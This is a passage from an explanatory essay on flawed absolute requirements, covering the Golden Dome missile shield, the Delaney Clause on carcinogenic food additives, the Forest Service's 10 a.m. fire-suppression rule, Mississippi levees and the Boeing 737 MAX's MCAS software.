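Parnas's argument about the size of the software has aged most. Programmers now routinely maintain programs that would have seemed enormous in 1985. Proofs have improved too. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. That is far less code than a missile shield would need, but far more than the 500 lines Parnas mentioned. Faster computers also make deadlines easier to meet, although the attacker still chooses how many objects the system has to track.

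Interceptors have also improved. The physicist David Wright, a critic of Golden Dome, told Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* that they can now hit "a bullet with a bullet" quite often under good circumstances. The Atlantic Council, arguing for Golden Dome, cites the lives that missile defences have saved in the Middle East.

Those defences had an easier task. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* points out that they worked against slower, shorter-range weapons. They also face one raid after another, so their operators can correct mistakes between raids, which Parnas considered essential for reliable software. A conventional missile that gets through may destroy a building, whereas Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, estimates that nine or ten small nuclear weapons could kill or injure half of Israel's population. He says the same number of Iranian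 missiles penetrated Israeli and American defences in 2024.

Better methods for coordinating computers only partly solve the problem of a damaged network. Castro and Liskov's method keeps machines in agreement if fewer than a third are faulty, but an enemy may destroy more than a third.

Parnas's points about unknown decoys, the lack of realistic tests and the lack of time for corrections come from the task rather than the limits of 1985 computers. The attacker designs the decoys and has every reason to keep them secret, so even a programmer who never made a mistake would have to guess what they looked like. Only the attacker can stage the real attack, so the defender cannot test the software against it beforehand.

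The 2025 order adds a difficulty unrelated to software. If the shield must stop any attack and has a finite number of interceptors, the attacker can defeat it by launching more warheads than the interceptors can hit. This counter-strategy, like the train that stops on the level crossing and stays there, makes the demand unrealizable. Designers can repair the demand by assuming a maximum number of warheads, but the enemy controls that number, and the shield gives it a reason to exceed the maximum. In their second article, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego expect Russia and China to respond with more warheads and new kinds of weapons. Since February 2026 no treaty has limited how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may deploy.

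The Atlantic Council's article on "Golden Zones" would change the requirement instead. It proposes defending a small set of military bases, command centres and critical infrastructure, much as SDI's planners proposed to defend missile silos. Most American cities would have no more protection than they had in 1983, but the defence could succeed even if many warheads got through, because its purpose would be to keep enough of the country's forces intact to deter an attack.

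## A food law that allowed no cancer-causing additive at any dose

Since 1958, the Delaney Clause in American food law has barred regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however little of it people eat. This demand is as absolute as the one for a perfect missile shield, though officials can meet it simply by refusing to approve the additive. But obeying the clause sometimes kept more dangerous chemicals in the food supply.

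### A ban that looked cheap

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, led a House investigation into chemicals in food that ended in 1952. The film star Gloria Swanson took up his cause. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) recounts how she begged several hundred women at a Congressional Wives Club lunch to make their husbands vote for his amendment.

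The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opposed a special rule for cancer because its own bill already required every additive to be safe. The House committee left the rule out of the bill it published in July 1958, but Delaney persuaded the committee to add it about two weeks later, just before the vote. The FDA's parent department dropped its objection once the wording required "appropriate" animal tests. Only one congressman, A. L. Miller, openly opposed the rule, saying it would be "impossible to administer".

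Witnesses who supported the clause argued mainly that medical science could not establish a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance, according to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987). Additives also seemed optional, since manufacturers used many of them only to make food more appealing. Few substances were suspected of causing cancer. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, cites a 1957 article by a government cancer scientist who wanted a ban but could name only four ingredients, eight dyes and three classes of contaminants as possible targets.

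The clause requires FDA to decide only whether a substance is a food additive and whether it causes cancer in an appropriate test. Both decisions take judgement. Scientists must decide, for example, whether benign tumours count and whether a result in one sex of one species is enough. But if both answers are yes, FDA must refuse permission, no matter how small the risk is or how useful the additive would be. Congress passed a nearly identical rule for food dyes in 1960.

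### When "none" depends on the instrument

Officials can enforce a total ban on a substance only when chemists can detect it. In the mid-1950s, according to Merrill, chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million (0.05 milligrams per kilogram of food) as zero. Later methods were more than a thousand times as sensitive. When FDA researchers tested 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels that 1955 methods would probably have missed.

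Congress explicitly made its rule for drugs and additives in animal feed depend on what tests could detect. Farmers could use a drug or additive that caused cancer if a government-approved test found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. One such drug was DES, a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster. The best tests for DES could detect 100 parts per billion in 1958, later one part per billion, and eventually amounts in parts per trillion.

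Suppose a beef liver contains two parts per billion of DES, so that a 100-gram portion contains 0.2 micrograms. Whether the liver is legal depends on the test:

| Smallest amount the test detects | Result for this liver | Most DES that a 100-gram portion could hold undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 parts per billion | No residue | 10 micrograms |
| 1 part per billion | Residue | 0.1 micrograms |
| 1 part per trillion | Residue | 0.0001 micrograms |

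The limit becomes 100,000 times stricter from the first row to the last, without any vote in Congress. FDA did have to approve each new test, but it could hardly keep using an old one that it knew missed residues.

Scientists were also finding more substances that cause cancer. Some occur naturally, such as the aflatoxins that mould produces on peanuts and maize, and others form when people grill meat. Industrial chemicals called PCBs had leaked into rivers and contaminated fish. The fish would be illegal if PCBs counted as food additives, so FDA decided that they did not, on the grounds that they served no purpose in the food. It never explained why peanuts with traces of aflatoxin did not become an illegal additive when a manufacturer put them in peanut butter. By 1988 FDA had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food.

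### The Delaney paradox

The clause caused the most trouble with pesticides, which Congress had dealt with separately in 1954. Regulators set a maximum residue, called a *tolerance*, for each pesticide on each raw crop, and could weigh the risk of cancer against the need for plentiful, affordable food. The 1958 law allowed the same residue in processed food as long as its concentration did not exceed the raw crop's tolerance. Turner stresses this because newspapers later reported, wrongly, that the clause had banned every trace of cancer-causing pesticides in processed food.

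But processing can concentrate a residue, as happens with the fungicide benomyl in tomato products. Suppose the tolerance for raw tomatoes is 5 parts per million, and a paste made from them contains 12. Because the residue in the paste exceeds the raw tolerance, it counts as a food additive, and the clause forbids it if the pesticide causes cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had taken over pesticide regulation in 1970, would then refuse a tolerance for the raw tomatoes too.

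EPA asked the National Research Council to study the effects of the clause. The council found that EPA had used it to refuse tolerances for new pesticides that were only weakly carcinogenic, but had never used it to revoke an old tolerance, usually because the agency lacked good enough data on the older products. About 90% of the estimated cancer risk from pesticides in food came from uses approved before 1978. Some pesticides in use carried an estimated lifetime risk as high as one in 10,000. Switching to a new product that did the same job at a risk of one in a million would cut the risk by 99%. But the clause could keep the new product off the market and so protect sales of the old one, a problem known as the *Delaney paradox*.

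Revoking old tolerances one at a time could also do harm. Nine fungicides suspected of causing cancer made up about 90% of fungicide sales, and farmers could generally use one in place of another. If EPA banned one, farmers might switch to a more dangerous one.

The council estimated how much of the cancer risk from 28 pesticides four possible rules would remove:

| | Rule covers all food | Rule covers only processed food and the crops it comes from |
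|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 100% | 55% |
| Risk of up to one in a million allowed | 98% | 35% |

The council compared the 98% with the roughly 55% that strict use of the clause would achieve, and concluded that permitting a small risk could protect people better than permitting none. But most of that difference comes from which foods the rules cover. About 45% of the risk came from foods that EPA treated as having no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables, so the clause did not apply to it. If both rules covered all food, banning every risk would remove slightly more risk than the one-in-a-million rule. The advantage of the one-in-a-million rule is that it would revoke only 32% of the tolerances for these pesticides instead of all of them.

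These figures are rough. The council assumed that every residue was at its legal maximum, and its measure of how strongly a pesticide causes cancer could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The council advised readers to look at the general pattern rather than particular numbers.

### The courts refuse an exception

In 1986 FDA approved two dyes for drugs and cosmetics applied to the skin, although both had caused cancer in animals. It estimated the risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for one dye and one in nine million for the other, and claimed an inherent power to ignore trivial risks. Merrill points out that this reading would have left the law's ban on cancer-causing additives with no effect. The general safety test already excluded additives with more than a trivial risk, and the ban would no longer exclude the rest. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals in 1987,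 although it agreed that "trivial" was a fair description of the risks.

EPA tried the same argument in 1988 for four pesticides, including benomyl. Another appeals court ruled that allowing them violated the clause, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The Supreme Court let the ruling stand, and an EPA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency had little choice but to revoke its permission for the four pesticides.

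Congress then passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, with a House vote of 417 to 0. The act removed all pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive, so the clause no longer applied to them. Residues in raw and processed food now had to meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a congressional report interpreted as a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. The act also added an extra safety margin for children.

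This reform ended the paradox, but among the roughly 265 million people then in the country, a risk of one in a million could mean about 265 cancers per pesticide over their lifetimes. Nobody can check such a risk by counting cases. By the rule of three used for aircraft, researchers would have to observe three million people without a case, but about one in four Americans develops cancer anyway. Regulators instead give animals large doses and use a mathematical model to estimate the effect of small ones. Turner asks whether regulators can measure a one-in-a-million risk accurately.

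Critics disagreed about whether the reform would be too lax or too strict. Food and Water, a campaign group in Vermont, said it would save 35 pesticides that the clause was about to outlaw. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that it could drive more than half of all agricultural pesticides off the market.

### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to dyes and other additives. In January 2025, after consumer groups petitioned it, the FDA withdrew its permission for Red No. 3, a dye used in food and in medicines that people swallow. The order gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers until January 2028.

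Large doses of Red No. 3 cause thyroid tumours in male rats. FDA explained in the Federal Register (2025) that these tumours are "of limited relevance to humans". The dye appears to cause them by raising the level of a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to this than people are. Studies in people have found no consistent change in the hormone, and experiments on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs found no cancer. The highest dose that had no such effect on male rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the people who consume the most take in about 0.25. (FDA calls this a 210-fold margin, although these two figures give about 143.)

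FDA concluded that Red No. 3 meets the general safety standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, but that it had to ban the dye anyway "as a matter of law". Several commenters on the petition asked FDA to consider how the tumours arise or how little of the dye people eat. FDA replied that the clause left it no discretion to do so.

### Who gets to decide how much cancer is acceptable

Supporters defend the clause as a limit on what officials can negotiate. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA, told Congress in 1960 that scientists would still use their full judgement to decide whether a substance causes cancer, and would lose only the power to approve it after finding that it does. Under a one-in-a-million rule, a manufacturer can dispute how much of the substance people eat, which model to use and how to convert a rat's dose into a human one. Any of these choices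 may change the estimate tenfold, but none of them matters under the clause. Campaigners also found a ban easier to explain. The campaign group Food and Water said that "No Cancer" would always be a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer".

The 1986 decision on the two dyes shows that pressure on officials is a real danger. A congressional committee found that FDA's commissioner and staff were at first unwilling to use the trivial-risk argument, and Merrill writes that the White House budget office seems to have played a significant part in the decision. A court still enforced the clause, though the dyes it kept out were almost harmless.

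People can still bargain over a fixed rule by arguing about whether it applies. The National Research Council found that EPA spent considerable resources on long assessments of whether a pesticide counted as a carcinogen. By 1990, FDA had concluded that the dye Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats. It ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year but allowed it in food for another 35 years. When FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress passed a special law to stop the ban.

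### Impossible or merely costly

Regulators could always comply with the clause by refusing to approve cancer-causing additives, so it was not a formulation failure in the strict sense. A spokesman for the California Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers could probably find other chemicals or methods to replace the four pesticides in *Les v. Reilly*, although they worried about what the courts might restrict next. Losing all the suspect fungicides would have cost growers far more, because some crops had no good alternatives.

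A diet cannot be free of carcinogens, because many occur naturally in food or form during cooking. No one can prove that a food contains none of a particular carcinogen either, because every test has a smallest amount it can detect.

If the aim was to reduce cancer, the clause partly solved the wrong problem, which is called an error of the third kind. Merrill cites an estimate by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto that nearly a third of cancers are related to diet, but no more than 1% to chemical additives, including pesticides. Even within that 1%, the clause could increase the risk by keeping a weak carcinogen from replacing a stronger one. Applying a zero-risk rule to every pesticide, old and new, on every food would have avoided this effect, but it would also have banned products that farmers already depended on. Congress had exempted pesticides on raw crops because it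 thought farmers could not do without them.

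## Putting out every forest fire by ten the next morning

In 1935 the US Forest Service told its crews to bring every fire under control by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. Like the Delaney Clause, which sometimes kept strong carcinogens in food by barring weaker ones, the rule could increase the danger it was meant to remove. The small fires that crews put out would have burned away fuel that later fed larger ones.

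### The rule and its record

In August 1910, fires burned more than 3 million acres along the Montana-Idaho border in 36 hours, according to KPBS's *What is the 10 a.m. rule?* (2026). They killed more than 90 people, including 78 firefighters. Foresters had disagreed over whether to use fire or keep it out of the woods, and the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting* says 1910 ended the debate. Congress doubled the Forest Service's budget the next year. Three men who had fought the 1910 fires, William Greeley, Robert Stuart and Ferdinand Silcox, later ran the agency one after another.

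For years, though, crews did not attack every fire. In *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service*, Earl Loveridge (1944) recalls that supervisors could send only a few men to a new fire. If those men failed in remote country with little valuable timber, they steered the fire towards more land like it and waited for the autumn rain. This was cheap in wet years, but from about 1917 the West became drier and the fires often ran into valuable forest.

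The agency's Southwestern Region tried to put out every fire promptly. The average area burned fell from 18,146 acres a year in 1921–25 to 6,290 in 1926–30, and firefighting cost slightly less. In May 1935 Silcox made this national policy. In his letter, he demanded "fast, energetic and thorough suppression of all fires in all locations" whenever the weather might be dangerous. Crews who missed the first deadline had to aim for ten the next morning, and then for ten each morning after that until they succeeded.

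The foresters who recommended the rule had sensible reasons. Smoke from one large fire could blind lookouts 100 miles away. Most firefighters were seasonal workers, and their superiors did not trust them to judge which fires were harmless. The foresters also borrowed a comparison Greeley had made as the agency's chief after the bad fires of 1926. On a ship, he had seen a sailor tap every link of the anchor chain each time it came up, even if it had been tested only a few hours earlier.

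The Forest Service judged the rule by acres burned and money spent, neither of which measured how much fuel was left in the forest. By those measures the rule did well. In the western national forests, fires burned an average of 455,340 acres a year in 1926–34 and 141,975 in 1935–43, at almost the same cost. Loveridge, an assistant chief of the agency, admitted that better weather, new roads, radios and the Civilian Conservation Corps, a federal jobs programme, had helped. But he also predicted that any future long and costly fire would be due mainly to a failure to follow the policy. On that view, every large fire was a failure to follow the rule, so no fire could count as evidence against it.

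### Fuel as a stock

Fuel in a forest means dead needles and branches, brush and small trees. If *F* is the amount at the start of a year, *g* is the yearly growth after some of it rots, and *b* is what fire burns that year, then

$$F_{\text{next year}} = F + g - b$$

Suppose lightning starts a fire on a calm day in a dry pine forest and a crew puts it out. The needles and branches it would have burned stay on the ground, and the small trees it would have killed grow tall enough to carry later fires into the treetops. The next fire has more to burn and is harder to stop. If the crew stops that one as well, *b* stays near zero and *F* keeps growing until a fire starts on a day when nobody can stop it.

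The heat that each metre of a fire's front gives off per second is

$$I = H \times w \times r$$

where *H* is the heat from a kilogram of fuel (about 18,000 kilojoules), *w* is the fuel burned per square metre in kilograms, and *r* is the front's speed in metres per second. Above about 1,700 kilowatts per metre, an attack on the front will probably fail even with bulldozers and aircraft.

Take an invented forest that gains half a tonne of fuel per hectare each year. If a mild fire burns off five tonnes every ten years, the fuel moves between five and ten tonnes. If crews put out every fire for 60 years after the last burn, it reaches 35. Let the front move at 2 centimetres a second on a calm day and 8 on a windy one, and burn all the fuel it passes over:

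| Forest | Fuel per hectare | Calm day | Windy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years since the last fire | 10 tonnes | 360 kW per metre | 1,440 kW per metre |
| Sixty years since the last fire | 35 tonnes | 1,260 kW per metre | 5,040 kW per metre |

Crews can stop both fires in the first row. In the second they can still stop the calm-day fire, but doing so preserves the fuel for a windy-day fire that is far beyond them. (A real front would not keep the same speed as fuel built up, and decay would eventually slow the growth.)

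The controller at the level crossing could escape its guarantees by holding the gate down until a queue formed, which made its own assumption false. The Forest Service unintentionally did something similar. Its rule could work only while most fires stayed mild enough to put out in time, and putting them out made later fires less likely to stay mild.

### The fires that get away

Firefighting also has an immediate effect, independent of fuel, on the share of burning that is severe. Suppose that without any firefighting, mild fires would burn 900 hectares of a forest and severe ones 100. If crews prevent 90% of the mild burning but only 20% of the severe, 90 hectares burn mildly and 80 severely. The severe share rises from 10% to 47%, although fewer hectares burn severely.

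Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the *suppression bias* and measured it in a simulation. They could hardly have measured it in the field, because people leave every fire alone in almost no forest. Each simulated fire started on a random day of a 150-day season, with its own sequence of winds and fuel moisture. It burned once with nobody fighting it and once under each of four kinds of firefighting. Under "maximum" suppression, crews arrived after one hour, and if the fire escaped them, they kept containing as much of it as its intensity allowed. Kreider and colleagues repeated this for 25 levels of dryness and 25 of fuel, simulating 5 million fires across the dryness levels and another 5 million across the fuel levels.

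On average, maximum suppression more than doubled the proportion of a fire's area that burned at high severity. It raised average severity as much as 102 years of climate change would have done without firefighting, under a scenario of high greenhouse gas emissions. The burned area also grew faster as conditions worsened:

| | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in burned area as the climate dries | 1.8% | 5.0% |
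| Time for it to double | 39 years | 14 years |
| Yearly growth in burned area as fuel builds up | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Time for it to double | 94 years | 19 years |
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |

Total burned area was still smaller with suppression than without it, so the 5% growth rate started from a much lower level. Suppression led to a period with little fire, followed by a steep rise in burned area.

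The simulation also leaves out the feedback in the fuel equation, because no fire in it affects a later one. Kreider and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative. They varied fuel separately, adding 0.036 tonnes per hectare a year of one class of dead wood, the estimated amount that suppression adds across the western United States. The forests in the model hold about 11 tonnes of this wood per hectare, so a century of suppression would increase it by about a third. Fuel builds up far more slowly at this rate than in the invented forest above, which suggests that the feedback is strong only in particular places.

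Kreider and colleagues also tested the opposite strategy, letting mild fires spread and fighting intense ones harder. This cut the proportion burned at high severity by about 15% compared with no firefighting. They concede that this strategy may not always be practical or safe.

### Where fuel matters less

The best field evidence for a change in fire behaviour comes from dry forests that used to burn often and mildly. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (2026) examined 110 sites in New Mexico's Jemez Mountains where scars in tree rings record past fires. The trees had survived several fires over the centuries, but since 1995 severe fires have burned 35 of the sites. We can't tell from those counts alone how much of the change is due to extra fuel and how much to a hotter climate.

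A 2026 study of giant sequoia groves in California, *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem*, is evidence against the fuel argument. It found no relationship between the years since a grove last burned and the proportion that burned severely, and it attributes fire behaviour mainly to weather and climate. But *Extreme Weather Magnifies the Effects of Forest Structure on Wildfire* (2025) found that severe fire was more likely both in hot, dry, windy weather and in dense, uniform stands with plenty of fuel between the ground and the treetops. Time since the last fire is only a rough proxy for that kind of structure, which may explain part of the disagreement. A 2025 review, *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*, notes that long-term monitoring of the effects of suppression is still rare and describes the question as unsettled.

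Climate accounts for a large part of the increase in fire. John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated in 2016 that human-caused warming had nearly doubled the forest area burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2015. On the worst days, fuel may make little difference to whether crews can contain a fire. Jonathan Coop, who led a study of about 3,500 fires in the United States and Canada, told Wyoming Public Media in *Fast-moving fires can scorch forests* (2026) that when fast-moving fires burn in those conditions, "there's not much we can do at a scale that matters".

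Some forests always burned severely. High in the Rocky Mountains, stands of lodgepole pine, spruce and fir typically went a century or more without fire and then burned in a dry year, killing most of the trees. Tania Schoennagel, Thomas Veblen and William Romme argued in 2004 that a few decades of firefighting had changed the fuel in these forests very little. Much of Yellowstone is forest of this kind, which is a reason to doubt the common claim that the 10 a.m. rule was to blame for the fires there in 1988.

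The shrublands of southern California may even need more firefighting. People start so many fires there that the shrubs may not have time to recover, according to SciTechDaily's *The Hidden Fire Crisis Building Across the Western U.S.* The same research found that 74% of the western United States now burns less often than it once did.

Suppression has surely saved towns as well, though there is no record of where a fire stopped at one acre would have spread. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) simulated a Mediterranean landscape and found that strong, active firefighting could cut the burned area by up to 89%. A town that would have burned in 1950 benefited greatly from the rule, even if the forest around it is more dangerous now.

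### Letting some fires burn

The National Park Service began to let some natural fires burn in 1968, and to set others on purpose, according to Montana Free Press' *The Forest Service and fire*. The Forest Service followed in 1972 with a plan for the Selway-Bitterroot Wilderness in Idaho and Montana, and dropped the 10 a.m. rule in 1978. Managers no longer had to stop each fire as soon as possible, and could accept some fire now to make later fires less severe.

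There is good evidence that this can work. The Washington Post's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes* (2026) reports a study in which mild fires that people set or let burn significantly lowered the chance of an extreme fire in the same place. Breakthrough Journal's *Trump's Reorganization Adds to Perfect Storm of Wildfire Risk* (2026) cites an analysis of many studies, which found that thinning and deliberate burning reduced wildfire severity by roughly 62–72%. But one round of fire may not be enough. *Resource objective wildfires shifted forest structure and fuels toward pre-fire-exclusion conditions* (2025) found that an Arizona wilderness where managers had let fires burn still had six times as many trees per hectare as in the past.

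The people who set the old goal had valued its simplicity, which the new goal lacks. Managers now have to decide which fires are safe, and they may be wrong. In 2022, two fires that the Forest Service had set in New Mexico escaped and merged into the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history. If a fire reaches a town, the manager who let it burn takes the blame, and nobody blames the one who put out a harmless fire forty years earlier.

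This helps explain why practice changed less than policy. Kreider and colleagues note that American crews still contain 97–99% of fires before they reach 300 acres. The researchers who reported the 74% figure estimate that catching up would take about 3.8 million hectares of burning a year for a decade, about three times the area of western forest that burned in the record year of 2020.

### Levees only

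American engineers had already abandoned a similar policy on the Mississippi. From the 1880s, the federal commission in charge of the lower river relied on levees, the earth banks along its sides, and rejected outlets that would let floodwater escape. It expected the confined river to scour its bed deeper and so make room for floods. The scouring didn't make enough room, and the levees cut the river off from the low land where floods used to spread. The same amount of water therefore rose higher between the banks, and the engineers had to raise the levees again. John Barry recounts the dispute over this policy in *Rising Tide* (1997).

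In 1927 the levees broke in many places. Water covered more than 20,000 square miles and drove over half a million people from their homes. To protect New Orleans, the authorities dynamited a levee downstream of the city. This emergency measure created the kind of outlet that the policy had ruled out, and it flooded the people who lived there.

Congress changed the policy the next year. The Bonnet Carré Spillway, which engineers completed in 1931, can divert 250,000 cubic feet of water a second from the river into a lake upstream of New Orleans. Other floodways run across farmland. In 2011 engineers blew open a levee in Missouri to use one of them, flooding about 130,000 acres to lower the river elsewhere. The plan still relies mainly on levees, but it now includes places where the river is allowed to flood.

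### Full suppression returns

In January 2025, wind-driven fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles. President Trump cited them in the first sentence of an executive order on wildfire that June. The Los Angeles fires are a weak argument against letting remote forests burn, since they spread through the kind of shrubland that already burns too often and then from house to house. The U.S. Forest Service reports that most buildings destroyed by wildfire are lost to fires that people start on private land, rather than to lightning fires in public forests.

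In April 2026 the secretaries of agriculture and the interior ordered "full suppression". The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, added that decisions should consider firefighters' safety and the probability of success, according to The Daily World's *Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk* (2026). WTOP News' *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (2026) reports that his department's new Wildland Fire Service told the Associated Press it would apply the strategy to every wildfire it manages.

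On 27 June, fire overran a helicopter crew that was attacking small fires in a remote part of Colorado, killing four of them. Timothy Ingalsbee, a former firefighter who campaigns for letting more fires burn, blames the policy of suppressing every fire, while the head of the Wildland Fire Service said he was certain that good decisions had put the crew there. By mid-August the national body that assigns crews and aircraft was telling managers it could not meet all their requests, according to Colorado Politics' *Firefighters' deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026). Fires had burned 7.3 million acres by then. *The Trump administration upended how the West fights wildfires* (Becker, Alonzo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a former Forest Service forester who calls putting the fires out a "year-to-year Band-Aid".

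We can't judge the policy from one bad season, because the weather was exceptionally hot and dry and any effect on fuel will take decades to appear. Even some people who accept the case for fire didn't want any that summer. Oregon's state forester, Kacey KC, told The Daily World that "there is not good fire right now on this landscape", and in a drought she may well be right.

Her argument supports full suppression for a season, not permanently. But a bill that a House committee approved in July 2025 would require federal agencies to put out every fire within 24 hours of detecting it, according to National Forest Advocates (2026). The requirement would apply even in cool, damp years, when fires are safest to leave alone.

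## The Boeing 737 MAX: a harmful constraint that did not make safety impossible

The 10 a.m. rule could make severe fires more likely even when crews carried it out well. Boeing's pilot-training target for the 737 MAX also did harm, but a safe aircraft could have met it. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing could have prevented this without giving up the target.

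### What Boeing set out to build

In 2011 Boeing decided to update the 737, which dated from 1967, because Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

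Boeing's task had three main terms:

- The aircraft would carry larger, more efficient engines on the existing airframe.
- It would handle much like the previous model, the 737 NG, and smoothly enough to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
- Pilots who already flew the NG would need no simulator training.

The FAA ranks such training from Level A, which may involve only reading, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted no more than 16 hours of Level B, which can consist of lessons and a test on a computer. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that this was a "design objective". Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

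The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the larger ones further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When test pilots pulled back on the control column in a tight, fast turn, they felt its resistance slacken, but FAA rules require it to change smoothly. Engineers tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. These did not solve the problem, so they added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

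The FAA's handling rule would have applied no matter how much training pilots received. Boeing therefore needed MCAS, or something like it, because of the engines and the old airframe, not the training target.

### One sensor and four seconds

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but on any one flight MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could raise the nose again with switches on the control column, but MCAS then reset and could push it back down.

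The first version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and acted only if a second sensor also measured a high G-force, as in a tight turn. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing removed the G-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures.

In October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention cutting the power. The next day, on Lion Air flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March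 2019 a sensor failed shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a *runaway stabilizer*, a fault they already knew, and start the standard procedure within four seconds. Because of this domain assumption, Boeing rated the failure as too mild to need a backup, so one sensor seemed sufficient. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to share those documents. American accident investigators later found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the other alarms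 that a faulty sensor sets off.

Suppose a sensor sticks at a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). MCAS would then misfire 10,000 times in a billion flight hours, and the limit is one catastrophic failure in that time. To meet that limit, pilots would have to save the aircraft in 9,999 of the 10,000 misfires. Of the three airline crews known to have faced a misfire, only the crew with a third pilot in the cockpit saved the aircraft.

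### What the training target influenced

The training target clearly influenced what Boeing called MCAS. Employees met in 2013 to discuss the name, and the minutes record a warning that emphasising a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use "MCAS" inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. Boeing's tracking database includes the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". Boeing points out that it repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it new. The committee accepts this but objects that Boeing played down the importance of MCAS.

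Pilots learned even less. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, said the aim was to avoid giving pilots more information than they would find useful.

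The target also affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also dropped a separate light to alert pilots when MCAS had failed, but said the existing Speed Trim light already covered this.

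### Listing the designs that remained

A practical way to test whether a constraint made safety impossible is to list the safe designs engineers could have built at the time and cross out those that break the constraint. If any remain, the failure was not a formulation failure.

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military aircraft, the KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

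The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and its main conditions included several features like the tanker's:

| Change | Possible without simulator training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree | Yes | Every MAX already had two sensors |
| MCAS activates only once each time the angle becomes too high | Yes | This is a change to the software |
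| Pilots can always overcome MCAS with the column alone | Yes | This is also a change to the software |
| A warning tells pilots that the sensors disagree | Yes | The approved design already included it |
| Pilots learn about MCAS | Yes | Computer lessons can explain it |
| Pilots practise handling MCAS failures in a simulator | No | This is what the target ruled out |

(The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that Boeing had to reroute some of the stabilizer's wiring, and that airlines had to test the sensors and make a check flight before each aircraft returned to service. None of this requires a simulator.)

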